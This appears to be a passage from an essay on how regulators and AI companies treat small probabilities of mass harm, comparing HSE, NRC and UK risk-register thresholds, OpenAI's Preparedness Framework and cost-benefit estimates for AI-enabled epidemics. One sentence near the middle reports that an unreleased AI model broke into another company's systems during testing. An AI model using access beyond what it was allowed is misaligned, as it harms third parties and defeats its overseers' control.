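A probability of one in a million can refer to one person's death or to a disaster that kills millions. Regulators set separate limits for the two because they are trying to prevent different things.

Health regulators mostly work with individual risk. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, allows residues of a cancer-causing animal drug in meat if they add no more than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Lawyers call a risk this small *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to matter legally. If all 330 million Americans had that exposure, it would cause about 330 cancers over their lifetimes, or four or five a year. The agency can treat the risk as trivial because it knows roughly how small the total harm is, which is different from ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that everyone gets cancer.

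Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle dangerous chemicals, a company must reduce an "intolerable" risk almost regardless of cost. It may run a risk in the middle region if it shows that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For a "broadly acceptable" risk, it usually only has to show that it follows up-to-date codes and good practice.

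HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limits for individuals, extending a framework from the nuclear industry to other hazards. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The lower limit matches Lewis's number, but falling below it only reduces how much a company has to prove. A company that stopped maintaining its safety valves because the risk was under 1 in a million would be breaking the rules, whereas a philosopher's discounting threshold would let it treat the risk as zero.

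HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An accident with 50 deaths, exactly at that limit, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the same expected toll were the limit for an event that killed 2.5 million people, its probability would have to be below 1 in 250 million a year. HSE wrote the limit for single industrial sites, so this calculation goes far beyond its intended use. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that people already misuse such targets. But the calculation shows that a regulator concerned about mass death has no obvious reason to ignore probabilities below one in a million.

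Nuclear regulators also use both kinds of limit. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or about one in two million a year. The commission also aims to keep each reactor's chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. This second limit can be much higher because a core can melt without killing anyone, as at Three Mile Island. With more than 90 reactors operating in the United States, it would allow nearly a 1% chance of core damage somewhere in the country each year.

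An epidemic can look trivial by a limit on each person's risk and alarming by a limit on accidents that kill many people. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people kills about one person in 3,200. At GovAI's baseline of 0.15% a year, the average person's risk of dying in such an epidemic is about one in 2.1 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But a chemical plant with the same 0.15% annual chance of an accident killing even 50 people would be at more than seven times HSE's limit. The second comparison is more useful for epidemic policy because the deaths would come all at once and overwhelm hospitals, which scattered deaths do not.

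### The UK's list of unlikely disasters

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts 95 national risks and linked scenarios by impact and likelihood. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. These percentages are the chance of the event over five years for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts the period is two years, because those threats change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from an earlier edition of the register, explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely.

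A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in the 5% to 25% band and has the highest impact score. The table shows where AI-enabled epidemics might fall, assuming one large enough to count in GovAI's model would also reach Britain. The last row uses the lower quartile from the follow-up survey, which includes laboratory accidents.

| Estimate | Epidemic, per year | Average person's risk of death, per year | Epidemic, over two years | UK likelihood band |
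|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, with capable AI | 1.0% | 1 in 320,000 | 2.0% | 1% to 5% |
| GovAI, baseline | 0.15% | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.3% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Sceptical quartile | 0.005% | 1 in 64 million | 0.01% | Below 0.2% |

GovAI makes a similar comparison with the 2025 register and finds that capable AI moves attacks by lone individuals into a more worrying category, which is one band higher on these numbers.

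The sceptic's figure falls in the lowest band, which has no stated floor. The government does not ignore a risk just because it is in that band. In the guide, it describes a national power outage as highly unlikely but still asks businesses to prepare for one. It also counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the country's most significant risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in the earlier edition, Britain has never had a large-scale deliberate attack of this kind, but the government does not think it can rule one out.

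For each risk in the register, officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This resembles tail discounting, though officials publish no cut-off. An official could reasonably leave out an epidemic that kills everyone and still plan for one that kills a few million.

The guide gives AI no separate likelihood score. It treats AI as a long-term pressure that could make many of the listed risks worse, and its example is faster cyberattacks, not a biological risk.

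### What OpenAI means by severe harm

AI companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm". Under its definition, an event is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to "hundreds of billions" of dollars.

GovAI concludes that its scenario with capable AI meets OpenAI's definition. GovAI's summary gives the threshold as $100 billion, about the value of the scenario's 12,000 extra deaths a year at the US price per death. But OpenAI's threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage if the event happens. GovAI's $100 billion is an expected yearly loss, which already reflects the low probability of an epidemic, and it puts a dollar value on deaths, which OpenAI counts separately from economic damage.

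GovAI's conclusion is still right, for a simpler reason. Its model counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires only thousands of deaths. But an attack of that size would also meet the definition if AI played no part in it, or if it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, so the definition doesn't help in deciding whether a risk is large enough to act on.

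Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI addresses likelihood without using numbers. Before it tracks a danger, it must identify a plausible way for the AI capability to lead to the harm. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools available in 2021. This requirement concerns something closer to the risk AI adds than to the overall probability of the event. At the "High" level, where a model makes attacks significantly more likely, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Someone who worries about Pascalian reasoning in AI companies could fairly complain that the framework puts a number on the size of the disaster but not on its probability. GovAI's model is an attempt to estimate that probability.

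The definition may change. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and another may have reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks.

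### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with the money value of its benefits, to decide how much to spend on safety. To put a money value on preventing deaths, they use the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by observing how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and how much people spend on safety products such as bike helmets. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

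This is expected-value reasoning with no minimum probability. It rarely leads to fanatical conclusions, because an analysis that counts only living people limits the stakes. Pascal's mugger therefore can't keep offsetting smaller probabilities by offering to save more people. At $11.8 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $3,900 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of saving all of them is worth $3.9 billion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth $3,900.

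In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of analysis to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

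They deliberately choose cautious assumptions for the rest of the calculation:

- With a world population of under 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

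The package's benefits exceed its cost, and about 80% of them go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Under a stricter test, in which the government pays $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cautious assumptions give a benefit of about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs.

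The weakest step is the claim that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Using Ord's estimates, they put the total risk at 1.85% over the decade, so the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third, which is a lot to expect.

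Shulman and Thornley's second argument depends much less on forecasts. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this cut would remove a fifth of the risk, and they think their pandemic measures could achieve it for less than $32 billion. This is a good argument for vaccines and wastewater monitoring, which also help against natural diseases. It doesn't apply to restrictions on AI models, which do nothing about natural pandemics.

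Shulman and Thornley prefer this approach partly because the argument from future generations would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in extinction risk, which voters would never accept. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce extinction risk by nearly as much. Whether or not they are right, a government that follows their advice can fund biosecurity without taking a view on fanaticism.

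### Where a safeguard breaks even

The value of a safeguard against AI-enabled epidemics is the dollar value of the harm multiplied by the share the safeguard removes. GovAI estimates that AI adds about $100 billion of harm a year. A sceptic who puts the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% a year, and expects 2.5 million deaths if one happens, gets 125 expected deaths a year, or $1.25 billion at $10 million per death.

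The sceptic's figure covers every outbreak that humans might cause, so AI's share must be smaller. The last column of the table uses an illustrative share of one tenth, or $125 million a year.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Share it must remove: GovAI's increment | Sceptic, all outbreaks | Sceptic, AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% | 8% |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 8% | 80% |
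| $1 billion | 1% | 80% | Can't break even |
| $10 billion | 10% | Can't break even | Can't break even |

Even if GovAI and the sceptic were both strict expected-value maximisers, they would disagree about a $10 billion safeguard that removes a quarter of the risk. It is a bargain on GovAI's estimates, but the sceptic thinks the entire problem costs less than $10 billion. She can therefore reject the safeguard without calling the risk Pascalian. Her probability of 1 in 20,000 a year is fifty times Lewis's threshold, and she should still pay for a $10 million safeguard that removes a tenth of AI's share. If she refused that too because 1 in 20,000 is too small to think about, she would need a threshold about as high as Buffon's.

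When a few million deaths are at stake, a safeguard usually stops being worth its cost while the probability is still far too high to count as Pascalian. Suppose an outbreak would kill 2.5 million people, each death is valued at $10 million, and a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of all outbreaks. The safeguard breaks even when the yearly chance of an outbreak is about 1 in 12,500. At one in a million, the expected loss is 2.5 deaths a year, or $25 million, which wouldn't justify spending much on a safeguard in any country.

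The answer also depends on whose deaths count. A US government that counted only its own citizens, about 4% of the world's population, would value GovAI's increment at roughly $4 billion a year instead of $100 billion, and the $10 billion safeguard would fail a cost-benefit test even on GovAI's figures. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans but note that US climate policy under President Biden counted harm to foreigners. They also point out that countries can share the cost of measures that none of them would fund alone.

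Any assessment of a safeguard should include the benefits lost as well as the money spent, since AI is also useful in science and medicine. A safeguard that removes a tenth of GovAI's increment prevents 1,200 expected deaths a year, but it would do more harm than good if it slowed medical research enough to cause more than 1,200 deaths a year.

### If the institutions are wrong

The fact that institutions manage small risks doesn't show that they are right to. Lewis acknowledges that people may over-insure, that slightly laxer airline safety might save enough money to be worth an extra disaster or two a year, and that perhaps people who work on asteroids should do something else. He replies that if these precautions are unreasonable, it's because their benefits don't justify their costs, not because small probabilities should be ignored in principle. An anti-fanatic could object that this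 reply assumes expected value is the right standard, which is the point in dispute.

Aviation is also a weaker precedent than it seems. One crash per million flights would mean dozens of crashes every year, so aviation regulators aren't dealing with an improbable event. The same is true of building codes, which cover millions of structures. Someone who accepts Monton's view that expected value is a suitable guide for long series of gambles could support these rules and still ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a single global disaster. Asteroid defence does guard against such a disaster, but much of its value comes from protection against smaller asteroids, which hit more often.

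Institutions also neglect some risks far above one in a million. Shulman and Thornley think the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes. If common practice were enough to justify airline safety rules, it would also justify that neglect. Common practice can show at most that taking precautions at these probabilities isn't eccentric. Any particular precaution still has to be justified by its costs and benefits.

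The argument for taking the estimates for AI-enabled epidemics seriously depends less on this comparison than Lewis's argument does, because the estimates are far above his threshold. Their best precedent is probably the limit on the probability of core damage at nuclear reactors. The limit applies to each plant separately, most plants will never have a meltdown, and the probability comes from a model because there have been too few meltdowns to estimate it directly. GovAI's baseline is 15 times that limit. But reactor models use records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable records of how often people decide to start an epidemic.
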